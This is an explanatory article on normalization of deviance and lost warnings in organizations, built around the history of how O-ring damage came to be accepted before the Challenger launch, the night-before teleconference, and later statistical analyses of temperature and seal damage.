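# Normalization of Deviance and the Silencing of Warnings Inside Organizations

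## What is normalization of deviance?

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which people in an organization come to accept departures from their own standards as normal because nothing bad has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named the process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had come back damaged from several earlier flights, and the engineers and managers responsible for them had kept recommending launches. The night before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them.

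The phrase soon spread beyond Challenger. In 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth after a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) used "normalization of deviance" in a heading of its report. Vaughan had been invited to take part in the investigation, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, so the board's agreement with her is not independent support for her theory. Doctors and nurses also took up the idea. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a notice on the US government's patient-safety site, recommended Vaughan's book as a model for tracing the causes of failure across a whole system.

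"Deviance" is used here in the sociological sense of a departure from a norm, and does not imply wickedness. The process starts with an anomaly, which is something a system does that its design or rules don't allow. People investigate it, find an explanation, decide that the system can tolerate it, and carry on. When it happens again, they compare it with the last occurrence, which did no harm, instead of with the original design. A slightly worse case then looks like a small step from something familiar. The Columbia board compared the engineers' past experience to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to hold ever larger departures from the design. Eventually, only someone who goes back to the original documents can see the deviance.

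### The accepted anomaly and the lost warning

People often use Vaughan's phrase for two questions about Challenger. One is how the people who inspected the damaged seals stopped seeing them as dangerous. The other is why the engineers' objection the night before the launch did not change the decision. Two invented examples show how different these questions can be.

Suppose a hospital has a rule that an infusion pump, the device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, must come out of service if it delivers over 5 percent more than its setting. A technician finds one running 6 percent high. She replaces a worn part and notes that the patient came to no harm. Some weeks later another pump runs 7 percent high, and since 6 percent did no harm, she cleans it and sends it back to the ward. Two years on, everyone knows that these pumps run a bit high, and nobody files a report for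 anything under 10 percent, though the written limit is still 5. If an inspector asked the staff whether they had any safety concerns, they would truthfully say no.

Suppose a maintenance fitter at a factory notices that the relief valve on a pressure vessel, which should open when the pressure gets too high, has begun to stick. He asks his supervisor to stop the line for a day. The supervisor writes "relief valve slow, fitter recommends inspection" in the weekly report. The production manager, who has to condense thirty such entries into five for the plant director, writes "minor valve maintenance outstanding". The director reads that and sees no reason to stop the line, though the fitter is as worried as before.

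The fault in the hospital's pumps is an accepted anomaly, because the people closest to the pumps no longer regard it as a problem. The factory has a lost warning, because somebody still regards the valve as a problem but that judgment does not affect the decision. A confidential hotline would do nothing about the pumps, because nobody on the ward sees anything to report. It would not obviously help the fitter either, who reported the valve through the proper channel to a supervisor who passed the report on.

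In real cases, the normalization of deviance and the silencing of warnings overlap. If the valve had stuck for years without incident and inspections had found it tolerable, the fitter would have to overturn a settled view as well as get attention. The Columbia board found that in both shuttle losses, worried engineers could not reverse earlier official assessments, even though those assessments rested on too little data and testing. Accepting an anomaly can therefore cause a later warning to be lost. The Thiokol engineers did speak up, and Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary for readers interested in whether employees dare to raise concerns, notes that fear of speaking does not by itself explain the disaster.

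Loose uses of Vaughan's term hide this difference. PSNet, for example, applies it to a culture in which people minimized unwanted test results, explained them away or dismissed them outright. But dismissing a result outright is not normalizing it in Vaughan's sense. The engineers she studied took each piece of damage seriously enough to analyze it, and their analysis persuaded them that the risk was acceptable.

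### The working vocabulary

A *near miss* is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not. If a hospital pump overdoses a patient, and the patient recovers only because a doctor happened to be at the bedside, the ward has had a near miss. The staff may take it as a sign that their safety margin is thin, or that the ward can handle such errors.

*Acceptable risk* is a formal label that reviewers use to record that they have examined a known hazard and decided it need not stop operations. It does not mean "small risk", as ordinary readers tend to assume. Vaughan explains in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that the shuttle had some 60 million component parts, and that the teams of engineers and managers responsible for them had to find each one an acceptable risk before a launch could go ahead. She describes the teams as routinely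 turning technical uncertainty into certainty in order to award the label. A manager could therefore learn from it that a review had taken place and how it had come out, but very little about how much the reviewers still did not understand.

A *waiver* is written permission to proceed without meeting a safety requirement. If the hospital's pumps are overdue for calibration, for example, the head of the department might sign a waiver allowing another month's use. Unlike an acceptable-risk label, a waiver leaves the requirement in place and records the breach. The danger comes with the sixth or seventh renewal, when signing has become routine.

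The *burden of proof* falls either on those who say that an operation is safe or on those who say that it is not. When data are scarce, this can decide the outcome, because whoever has to prove their case will probably fail. NASA's engineers normally had to show that it was safe to fly. The Columbia board found that before both shuttle losses, managers in effect asked them to show that it was unsafe. Columbia's engineers wanted photographs of the shuttle in orbit to judge the damage, but managers wanted them to show first that the photographs were needed, which was hard to do without them.

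*Production pressure* is the pressure that schedules, budgets and competitors put on people to keep working rather than stop to investigate. On the ward, it might be just a shortage of pumps. Even without an order, a technician who knows that withdrawing a pump will delay someone's treatment has a reason to find 7 percent tolerable.

### Where the idea came from

The British sociologist Barry Turner had worked out much of this eighteen years before Vaughan's book. He read the reports of public inquiries to find what disasters had in common, and an early article compared three of them. *Barry Turner* (2023), by Bills, Costello and Cattani, traces how this work grew into *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) and its sequence of six stages. At first, people hold accepted beliefs about hazards and take precautions to match. During the second stage, which Turner called the incubation period, events that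 contradict those beliefs build up unnoticed, sometimes for years. A precipitating event then exposes them, and the disaster begins. Rescuers improvise, and afterwards inquiries and their recommendations bring beliefs and precautions back into line with reality.

Warning signs often go unnoticed before a disaster, although an inquiry can usually find them in the files. Turner sorted the reasons into four groups. First, people hold rigid assumptions, fix on a conspicuous problem (a "decoy") that hides a bigger one, or disregard complaints because they come from outsiders. Second, they have trouble handling information in complicated situations, where the relevant facts are mixed with a lot of noise. Third, they let precautions lapse because the regulations are out of date or nobody knows them. Fourth, they are reluctant to fear the worst, so they play down a danger even as it emerges.

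Organization itself contributes to large disasters, because an ordered hierarchy can carry out a large mistake as efficiently as a large task. "Large-scale disasters need time, resources and organization if they are to occur", Turner wrote, and he thought that a single error by one person rarely caused one in an area believed to be secure.

Turner made a distinction similar to the one between an accepted anomaly and a lost warning. If the only failure was a poor response to a recognized warning, he was inclined to call the event an accident. A disaster grows out of many discrepant events that people did not perceive, or perceived wrongly. The incubation period is therefore mainly a theory of why danger goes unrecognized, but Turner also listed disregarded complaints and added that powerful groups can specify which hazards count, and may clash with others who see the situation differently.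 *Disaster Incubation*, an essay on the concept, quotes the question behind his book, which was what stopped people from "acquiring and using" advance warning information. That question covers both failing to get a warning and failing to act on it.

Scholars seldom cited Turner's book at first. Vaughan later said it had a cult following that spread by word of mouth. She credited Turner with showing that disasters have long gestation periods, full of early signs that people ignored or misread.

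In *Challenger: Fine-tuning the odds until something breaks* (1988), the management scholars Starbuck and Milliken trace serious failures to past success. Suppose a plant services a machine every thirty days and it never fails. Someone reasonably proposes forty-five days, and later sixty. Each extension makes a breakdown a little more likely, but each month without one makes the staff more confident that none is coming. Past success changes what people believe about the odds of future success, and people also get used to things. Starbuck and Milliken add that engineers and managers have different responsibilities and pursue partly inconsistent goals while trying to learn from experience. The adjustments lower the real chance of success, and they continue until a serious failure occurs.

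Uncomfortably, fine-tuning is also how organizations get rid of waste. Thirty days may well have been too cautious. To people inside the plant, an extension that trims an excessive margin looks the same as one that uses up the last of a necessary margin, since both are followed by a month without incident. The plant can also use up its margin without breaching a written standard, whereas the hospital breached one with its pumps.

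Vaughan documented in detail how the acceptance happened. She used interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors, including over 9,000 pages of sworn testimony, to reconstruct the decisions about the boosters from 1977 onward. The shuttle's engineers noticed the anomalies, whereas the discrepant events Turner described build up unnoticed or misunderstood. The engineers first treated each new anomaly as an increased risk, then analyzed it, and then officially redefined it as normal and acceptable, recording each step and the reasons for it in the paperwork.

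### Following the rules, or weighing the odds

Vaughan began by looking for a case of an organization that broke its own rules, and after reading the official report on the accident she thought NASA was a typical example. In the archive she found "something completely different", she told Columbia Magazine. Actions that the presidential commission had listed as rule violations in fact conformed to NASA's rules. Her later essay *Theorizing disaster* describes how working through her own mistakes led her to find mistakes in the documentary record, and so to revise the history.

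She argues that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct". The engineers and managers drifted while following the required procedures, partly because doing so assured them that their risk assessments were correct. She gives three causes in combination: the beliefs the booster team built up about its own hardware, a wider culture in which cost and schedule were legitimate concerns, and what she calls structural secrecy, in which the division of labor and the chain of reporting hid information without anyone intending it.

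The rival explanation is amoral calculation, in which managers knew the danger, weighed it against the gains and went ahead. Vaughan takes the phrase "amoral calculators" from a 1984 article by Robert Kagan and John Scholz, who acknowledged that some managers break rules out of incompetence or because they misunderstand them. Well-known cases support the model. Executives who fixed prices for heavy electrical equipment admitted that they had known it was illegal. In the Ford Pinto affair, documents surfaced in which the company compared the cost of redesigning the car with a monetary value for the deaths that would occur if it did not.

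Much of the evidence the public saw after Challenger, such as the tight schedule, the known damage and the overruled engineers, fits either account. The accounts differ on what the managers believed when they said yes, and on how production pressure influenced them. A calculating manager consciously weighs that pressure when making a decision. Vaughan thinks it acts earlier, on engineers and managers alike, by shaping which choices seem reasonable to them before they weigh anything. She argues that this matters for regulators, because fines and prosecutions work by penalizing violations, and people who sincerely believe they are operating safely and within the rules don't expect a penalty.

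## How did O-ring damage come to be accepted before Challenger?

Vaughan and those who blame amoral calculation disagree about what the booster engineers and managers believed before each flight. The engineers and managers left an unusually full record because NASA wanted a written justification for every launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident collected that record in 1986 and printed much of it.

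### What the joint had to do

Each booster was a steel tube made of four segments, which crews stacked at the launch site. The rim of one segment (the tang) slotted into a U-shaped channel in the rim of the next (the clevis). Two O-rings, rubber loops about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to close the gap between the metal parts. Heat-resistant putty filled the space between the rings and the burning fuel.

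At ignition, pressure would push the putty outward, compressing the air ahead of it. The air would then force the first ring, the primary, into the gap and seal it. If the primary failed, the secondary ring behind it would seal in the same way.

Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, let alone burn them, so any burn mark meant that the joint was not working as designed. Thiokol had borrowed much of the design from the Air Force's Titan III rocket, one of the most reliable ever built. But the Titan's insulation fitted tightly at the joints, and its single O-ring was only a backup. Thiokol's rings had only putty in front of them and had to take the full pressure.

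### The tests of 1977

In 1977 Thiokol tested the strength of a steel case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The case held, but instruments in the joint showed the tang and clevis bending away from each other, when the designers had calculated that pressure would press them together. The gap opened by as much as 0.052 inch. Engineers called this "joint rotation", and it meant that the rings would lose some of their squeeze just after ignition, when they had to seal.

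Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems and planned no further tests of it. At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, engineer Leon Ray disagreed. In October 1977 he reported that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable" and recommended redesigning the tang. He wrote two memos, in January 1978 and January 1979, which his branch chief John Miller signed. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. Ray also took the data to an O-ring manufacturer, whose staff initially thought that the ring "was being asked to perform beyond its intended design".

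NASA settled for larger rings and thicker shims, the thin metal strips that tightened the joint. Ray had not come to see the gap as normal, so this stage was a case of a lost warning rather than normalization. The two engineering teams kept arguing about the size of the gap for years. In August 1985 they agreed to hold a "referee test", but they had not finished it when Challenger flew.

### A label, and a waiver to get around it

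Before the first shuttle flight in April 1981, NASA put the joint on its Critical Items List, which sorted parts by the consequences of failure. Category 1 meant that a failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. Category 1R meant the same for a part with a backup, so two things would have to go wrong. The joint received a 1R in November 1980. But according to its entry on the list, nobody could verify that the secondary ring would work as a backup once the pressure passed about 40 percent of its maximum, because the joint would have opened too far. Thiokol's engineers had written the entry, and Marshall's engineers had to sign it. The 1R label did not show their disagreement, but Vaughan notes that the entry's text recorded it accurately.

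New tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that they could not rely on the backup O-ring, and in December they removed the R, for "redundant", from the joint's criticality rating. The shuttle program's rules required such systems to survive one failure, so NASA needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead. Weeks denied it, and said that people in the program thought of the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things we had".

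The new label changed few minds. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall from November 1982, still regarded the secondary ring as a working backup except in rare cases where the dimensions of the parts combined badly. Glynn Lunney, who had helped approve the waiver, told the commission much the same. Some Thiokol and Marshall paperwork still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards. Although NASA had formally declared that the joint had no dependable backup, the people running the boosters went on reasoning as if it did, and most of the later arguments for flying depended on that backup.

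### The flight readiness review

Before every launch, NASA held a flight readiness review. It began with the contractor, went up through several boards at Marshall and ended at headquarters, usually about ten days before the flight. Vaughan describes the process as aggressive. The teams distributed their risk assessments in advance, then defended them aloud to people from outside the team whose only job was to find flaws in the analysis.

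In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan found that decisions about the boosters went through the same five steps again and again:

1. A sign of potential danger appears.
2. Officials acknowledge it.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

The flight then supplies new evidence, and the cycle can start over.

Inspectors found the first burned O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inch into a primary ring. No recovered booster ever showed deeper damage to a ring in a field joint, the type of joint between booster segments. Yet nobody raised it at the next readiness review or logged it in Marshall's problem-tracking system. Thiokol suspected that holes in the putty had let a jet of gas through, and began to test the putty.

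The cycle began in earnest after the February 1984 flight, when two primary rings, one from a field joint and one from the nozzle joint, came back burned about 0.04 inch deep. Thiokol filed a problem report and presented the erosion at the next readiness review as a technical issue. Its engineers had calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber. In the laboratory, they had also cut 0.095 inch out of a ring, and the ring still held about three times the motor's pressure. According to the commission's appendix on the readiness reviews, the term "acceptable" erosion first appeared that March. Later that month, headquarters approved the next launch, accepting that some erosion might occur. The shuttle flew on April 6 and came back with another eroded ring.

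Some engineers objected. Keith Coates, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that Thiokol's plan for resolving the problem was "very weak". George Morefield, the chief engineer of another booster contractor, told Mulloy he thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's. Headquarters asked for a formal review of the joints but made the request outside the readiness process, so the next flight did not have to wait for an answer. Thiokol gave its final response in August 1985.

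Calculating a limit and testing beyond it is good engineering practice, but this test exceeded the limit by only 0.005 inch. Engineers were also now asking how much rubber the gas could safely remove, rather than why gas was reaching the rubber at all. The original standard allowed no erosion, but after March 1984 the standard in practice allowed up to 0.090 inch.

### How the second round used the first

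On January 24, 1985, a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights in Florida, with its joints at 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Hot gas blew past the primary O-rings in two field joints and both nozzle joints, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, found the grease between the rings "absolutely jet black". In earlier field-joint damage, a jet of hot gas had usually burned a ring that was already sealing. This time gas got past the ring while it was still moving into place, and Boisjoly described "a race" between the erosion and the seal.

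Mulloy sent an urgent message asking for every earlier case of erosion and the reasons for accepting it. Thiokol replied in February with its most detailed analysis so far, concluding that low temperature had made the leakage more likely and that the next flight could behave in the same way, but that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". Two weeks later, the analysis was reduced to a single chart for headquarters, which did not mention temperature. The chart described the problem as an "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy" and referred the reader to the readiness review of March 1984.

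That reference is the clearest trace of how the standard moved. The reviewers compared the new damage with what they had accepted the year before, so it looked mild. The two burns in the field joints were 0.010 and 0.038 inch deep, no worse than those of 1984 and far below the 0.090-inch limit. But Mulloy later explained that this limit applied only if the primary ring sealed, and the January flight was alarming because gas had got past that ring. The "redundancy" on the chart was the backup that NASA had removed from its list two years earlier. Nobody had proposed that soot and heat at the secondary ring should count as normal, but they became acceptable because the argument for accepting erosion was already on record.

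Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, calls the first acceptance of damage the critical one. "You can't go back", a manager told her. She thinks the team read the later evidence sensibly, given what it already believed. Cold, for instance, was a weak signal because nobody expected three such cold nights again. Boisjoly recalled "no scramble to get temperature data". Vaughan also says the engineers had no evidence at the time that temperature was to blame. That is too generous, since Thiokol had put the connection in writing within weeks of the cold-weather flight. By June, its engineers had also tested the rubber by squeezing pieces of ring between metal plates and then drawing the plates apart, as the joint would in flight, when a ring had a fraction of a second to respond. At 100 degrees the rubber kept contact with the metal. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds.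 At 50 degrees it had not recovered after ten minutes, when they stopped the test.

Vaughan's account better fits the erosion that appeared on nearly every flight in 1985. After assembling a joint, technicians checked the rings by blowing air between them. At low pressure the putty could hold the air back and hide a bad seal, so NASA and Thiokol raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure made holes in the putty, and gas later came through them. In the first nine flights, only one field joint showed any ring damage. After the pressure reached 200, over half the flights had field-joint damage. The share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and eventually to 88 percent.

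NASA and Morton Thiokol knowingly accepted some O-ring erosion so that they could be certain the rings were in position. They thought a little erosion was acceptable because each joint had two rings, and they therefore took regular damage as a sign that they understood the joint.

### The burned-through seal and the launch constraint

The flight of April 29, 1985 should have undermined this confidence. When Thiokol took apart one of the flight's nozzle joints on June 25, after another shuttle had flown, it found that the primary O-ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had then eroded the secondary O-ring by 0.032 inch.

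Mulloy told the commission that this was a new and significant event "that we certainly did not understand", but within a week he presented it to headquarters as closed. Technicians had checked that joint at only 100 pounds of pressure, and he concluded that the putty had hidden a ring that could not seal and that a check at 200 pounds would catch the next one. He also offered, for the first time, reasons to accept erosion of a secondary ring. Sally Ride, the astronaut and physicist who sat on the commission, later suggested to him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joints was suspect too. Mulloy answered that the field joints already had the stronger check. The weaker check explained how a faulty ring could have gone undetected in the nozzle joint, but the stronger check also made more holes in the putty.

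In July, Mulloy and Marshall's problem assessment committee also placed a launch constraint on the nozzle joint. Marshall's rules then required someone to solve the problem or show why it would not happen on the coming flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He testified that he had waived it for Challenger's flight too, but the commission found no record of that waiver. He understood a constraint to mean that he had to "address" the problem at each readiness review by showing that the latest damage fell within past experience and that the earlier analysis still held.

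The commission considered this one of the clearest failures in the history. Richard Feynman, another physicist on the commission, called the reasoning "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return became a reason to lower the standard a little. Vaughan rejects the comparison. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article on her book by the consultancy Aerossurance, quotes her objection that the commission took "waiving" to mean arbitrarily setting a requirement aside, when a waiver at NASA was a formal procedure backed by engineering analysis.

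Vaughan has a good answer to the charge of recklessness, but a formal procedure can still be a poor safeguard. If a manager can lift a launch constraint by showing that the damage resembles earlier damage, the constraint will not stop a recurring problem. Vaughan and the commission also disagree on a point of fact. She maintains that managers broke no rules in these years, but the commission cited a NASA requirement that Marshall report launch constraints to the next level of management, and found that managers at that level and at headquarters apparently did not know about this constraint.

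### Why a careful procedure let the standard slip

By late 1985, readiness reviews routinely described ring damage as "within experience base". In November Mulloy told headquarters that a burned nozzle ring was "within previously accepted experience". In December headquarters heard that the last flight had produced no anomalies, although rings in both its nozzle joints had eroded. The commission traced this to a rule of thumb in the tracking system, under which staff followed up only anomalies outside the range of earlier flights, so people had less reason to report a fault the more often it occurred.

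Boosters also came back too slowly to be inspected before the next reviews. On January 15, 1986, reviewers at headquarters heard that a flight launched three days earlier had no anomalies. The Marshall boards had all met before they could inspect that flight's boosters, which turned out to have burned O-rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint.

Vaughan adds that outsiders at a review could challenge only the analysis that the booster team brought them. They could find a wrong number on a chart but were badly placed to notice that the team had been asking the wrong question for several years. A U.S. House committee similarly concluded that the reviews could not be expected to stop a flight over a design flaw that the project's managers had already judged acceptable.

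The demand for rigor also had a drawback. Engineers needed data to support any recommendation, and the data they had indicated that the rings would hold. Vaughan argues that a hunch was not enough to interrupt the schedule in the face of such data, even for tests to find out why the joint behaved as it did. NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" after the fourth flight, which made developmental testing even harder. Completing every required step assured the team that it had done all it could for safety. The team was diligent, but no stage of the review required anyone to compare the current rings with the original design.

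### Boisjoly's memo and the seal task force

On July 31, 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that the company had "mistakenly accepted" a position of flying without fear of failure while it looked for a solution. The burned-through nozzle seal had changed his view. If the same thing happened in a field joint, he wrote, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, because the secondary O-ring could not respond fast enough as the metal parts separated. Failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order-loss of human life". He asked for a team dedicated to the problem, with the field joint as its first priority.

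On August 19 Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed headquarters on the full history of erosion. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but said it was safe to continue flying. The commission later judged that headquarters had heard enough that day to require a fix before the next launch. Lund announced a task force the next day, and by the end of the month Thiokol had sent NASA 43 possible designs for the field joints and 20 for the nozzle joints.

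The company's ordinary routines then held up the task force. Only eight to ten engineers were committed to it. Staff in manufacturing and quality control had other work, and people elsewhere resisted giving the help it needed. On October 1 Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, opened his progress report with the word "HELP!" and complained that the team was producing more paperwork than engineering data. Three days later Boisjoly protested that even NASA could see the team was being blocked. By December the team had run one hot-gas test, which mainly showed that the test chamber needed a redesign. Ebeling told his colleagues on the task force that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint. When the commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

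Vaughan points out that the Thiokol engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch kept recommending flight in the formal reviews of 1985, even as their worries grew. Boisjoly's memo described a danger to life, but the shuttle's formal status was still acceptable risk, and the existence of a task force made it easier to leave that status unchanged.

In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Normally a problem was closed only after someone had fixed it and verified the fix. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer on the task force, nonetheless recommended closing the O-ring problems and gave seventeen reasons, among them the task force's work to date. The commission's chairman asked him why he would close a problem he was still trying to solve. "Because I was asked to do it", Russell said. Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request,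 but that the staff who ran the tracking system had entered it by mistake. Their entry of January 23, 1986 listed the problem as closed. Four days later, a forecast of cold weather at the launch site led Thiokol's engineers to argue against launching Challenger in a teleconference with NASA.

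## Why did the engineers' objections not stop the Challenger launch?

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, alerted the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident to the teleconference, according to the Online Ethics Center. Most of what is known about the call comes from its participants' later testimony to the commission. Their accounts agree on most of the sequence of events but differ on the tone of the call and the meaning of some remarks.

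### The forecast and the first call

NASA called off the launch at 12:36 p.m. on January 27 because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. When managers asked whether anything stood in the way, nobody mentioned the boosters. Lawrence Wear, who managed the booster motors at Marshall, then asked a Thiokol manager whether the company was worried about the cold, given what it had said after the cold launch of January 1985. The question reached Utah, where Robert Ebeling called a meeting of engineers at about 2:30 p.m. Florida time. He recalled that they were "very adamant" about the cold because the forecast was far below any temperature at which the boosters had flown or been qualified.

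Ebeling phoned McDonald, who obtained a forecast of 22 degrees Fahrenheit at about six in the morning and 26 at launch time. McDonald told Ebeling to involve Lund, the vice president of engineering, and to have the engineers recommend a minimum launch temperature. McDonald wanted an engineering decision, "not a program management decision".

At 5:45 Thiokol's engineers told Marshall that the launch should wait until at least noon. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, heard a recommendation to delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only "some questions and issues" on the same call. Lovingood suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program. At 6:30 Lovingood phoned Reinartz again to say that NASA should not launch if Thiokol persisted. Reinartz later confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to take the matter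 to Aldrich's level.

### Thiokol's case and NASA's replies

The main call began at 8:45 p.m. with 34 people at three sites, 16 from NASA and 18 from Thiokol. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued that cold would harden the O-rings and thicken the grease around them, so the primary ring would take longer to seat. Boisjoly later compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

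The delay mattered because the joint opened as the pressure rose. Thiokol believed the secondary ring could take over during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition. It was less likely to seal over the next 0.16 seconds, and unlikely to seal after that.

Boisjoly's main evidence was the black grease he had found behind two primary rings, in arcs of 80 and 110 degrees, after the 53-degree flight of January 1985. Somebody on the line objected that gas had also passed a ring on the October 1985 flight, at 75 degrees. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had shown far more of it. He could not put a number on his concern when asked, but he said that conditions were moving "away from goodness". Lund then presented the recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53 degrees. Thiokol chose that limit because no shuttle had flown colder, and it had not calculated that the rings would fail at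 52.

Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked Joe Kilminster, his counterpart at Thiokol, for a recommendation, and Kilminster backed the engineers. Mulloy replied that NASA had accepted years earlier that the joint might have only one effective seal, and that nothing in the charts changed its reasons for flying anyway. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing to add a joint temperature limit to the launch rules on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He said a 53-degree rule might force NASA to wait until April. Others remembered a blunter version: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy granted that he might have used some of those words.

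George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled at Thiokol's recommendation, though he later explained that he meant its reading of some of the data. He also said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so the company could have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation.

### The caucus

Kilminster instead asked for five minutes off the line, but the caucus lasted about thirty. Jerald Mason, Thiokol's senior vice president in Utah, opened it by saying that a management decision was necessary. Thompson walked up the table and sketched the joint on a pad for the managers, but stopped when he saw he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly tried again with photographs of the soot. He recalled that no engineer spoke in favor of launching at any point.

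Mason then asked Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, made the decision among themselves. Tests had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.125 inch cut out of it, about three times what they took to be the worst previous erosion. They also reasoned that if the primary ring failed to seal, the secondary ring was in position and would seal.

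The cut-ring tests showed how much rubber the joint could lose and still seal, but they did not address Boisjoly and Thompson's fear that an intact ring would be too stiff to seat in time. The managers were also relying on a second ring that NASA had officially stopped counting as a backup in 1982.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone had further comments, and nobody spoke. In the page he faxed afterwards, Kilminster conceded that colder rings would be harder and take longer to seat, but called the temperature data inconclusive. Boisjoly testified that he left the room "feeling badly defeated", though he accepted that managers had a right to hear an engineer and decide otherwise.

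The engineers fell silent, but they had not changed their minds. On the drive to work the next morning, Ebeling told his daughter that Challenger would blow up, as she recalls in The Public's Radio's *40 Years After Challenger*.

### Who had to prove what

Lund told the commission that he had changed his mind because Thiokol's usual role was reversed, though he realized this only days later. Marshall had always made Thiokol defend its claim that a motor was ready to fly. That evening, Lund said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. Boisjoly recalled a colleague saying that the decision to launch had already been made and the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was unsafe.

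No one could have met that standard. The boosters had never flown with rings below 53 degrees, and the shuttle that flew at 53 had returned safely. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that any proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of Challenger's six field joints held. Boisjoly agreed. He had argued that the cold would make the joint behave differently, so earlier successes were a poor guide.

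Participants disagree about whether the burden of proof shifted. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), in *Representation and Misrepresentation*, quote Brian Russell of Thiokol, who thought the call was much like an ordinary readiness review. Hardy said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, but McDonald testified that NASA had asked for more data to show that temperature by itself made the problem more serious.

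Mulloy's remark about the launch rules suggests how the burden of proof could shift without anyone intending it. He treated the 53-degree limit as a proposed change to the existing rules, which the engineers would have to justify. The engineers were comparing the launch with past flights, so to them the cold was the change. They had the better claim, because a readiness review was supposed to establish that this particular launch was safe. Robison and colleagues argue that evidence of increased risk should have been enough to make NASA pause.

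Something similar happened over ice the next morning. Water left running to protect the pipes had frozen all over the launch tower. A vice president of Rockwell, which built the orbiter that carried the crew, told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this to mean a small additional risk, since Rockwell had not asked him to stop the launch. The commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and ruled out ice as a cause of the accident. But it also found that NASA appeared to be asking a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe.

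### What the flight record contained

The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers found that managers had compared only the flights with damaged O-rings. The ring temperatures on these seven flights ranged from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit. The coldest flight had the most damage, but the warmest had the second most, so there was no obvious trend.

When the undamaged flights are included, the data show that damage was more common at lower temperatures. Damage occurred on three of the twenty flights at 66 degrees or warmer, and on all four at 63 or colder. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. Without the undamaged flights, there is no evidence of how often warm rings survived unharmed.

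Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, asked what would have counted as proof that the launch was unsafe. Since the damage varied from flight to flight, they argued that the answer had to be a probability. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event changes with some other quantity. Each shuttle had six field joints, and so six primary rings that might be damaged. If *p* is the chance that any one of them is damaged at joint temperature *t*, the model is

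ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b**t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps *p* between 0 and 1 at any temperature. Data from 23 earlier flights determine *a* and *b*, and a negative *b* means that cold raises the risk.

The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* presents a model of this kind for erosion alone. At the leak-check pressure used for Challenger, the log-odds of erosion for each ring are 8.3 − 0.17*t*, where *t* is the joint temperature in °F. Each ring's chance of erosion is then about 1 percent at 75 degrees, 33 percent at 53 and 95 percent at 31, the joint temperature predicted for Challenger. Leak-check pressure had no statistically significant effect on the field joints in this model, although the commission had blamed it for much of the increase in damage.

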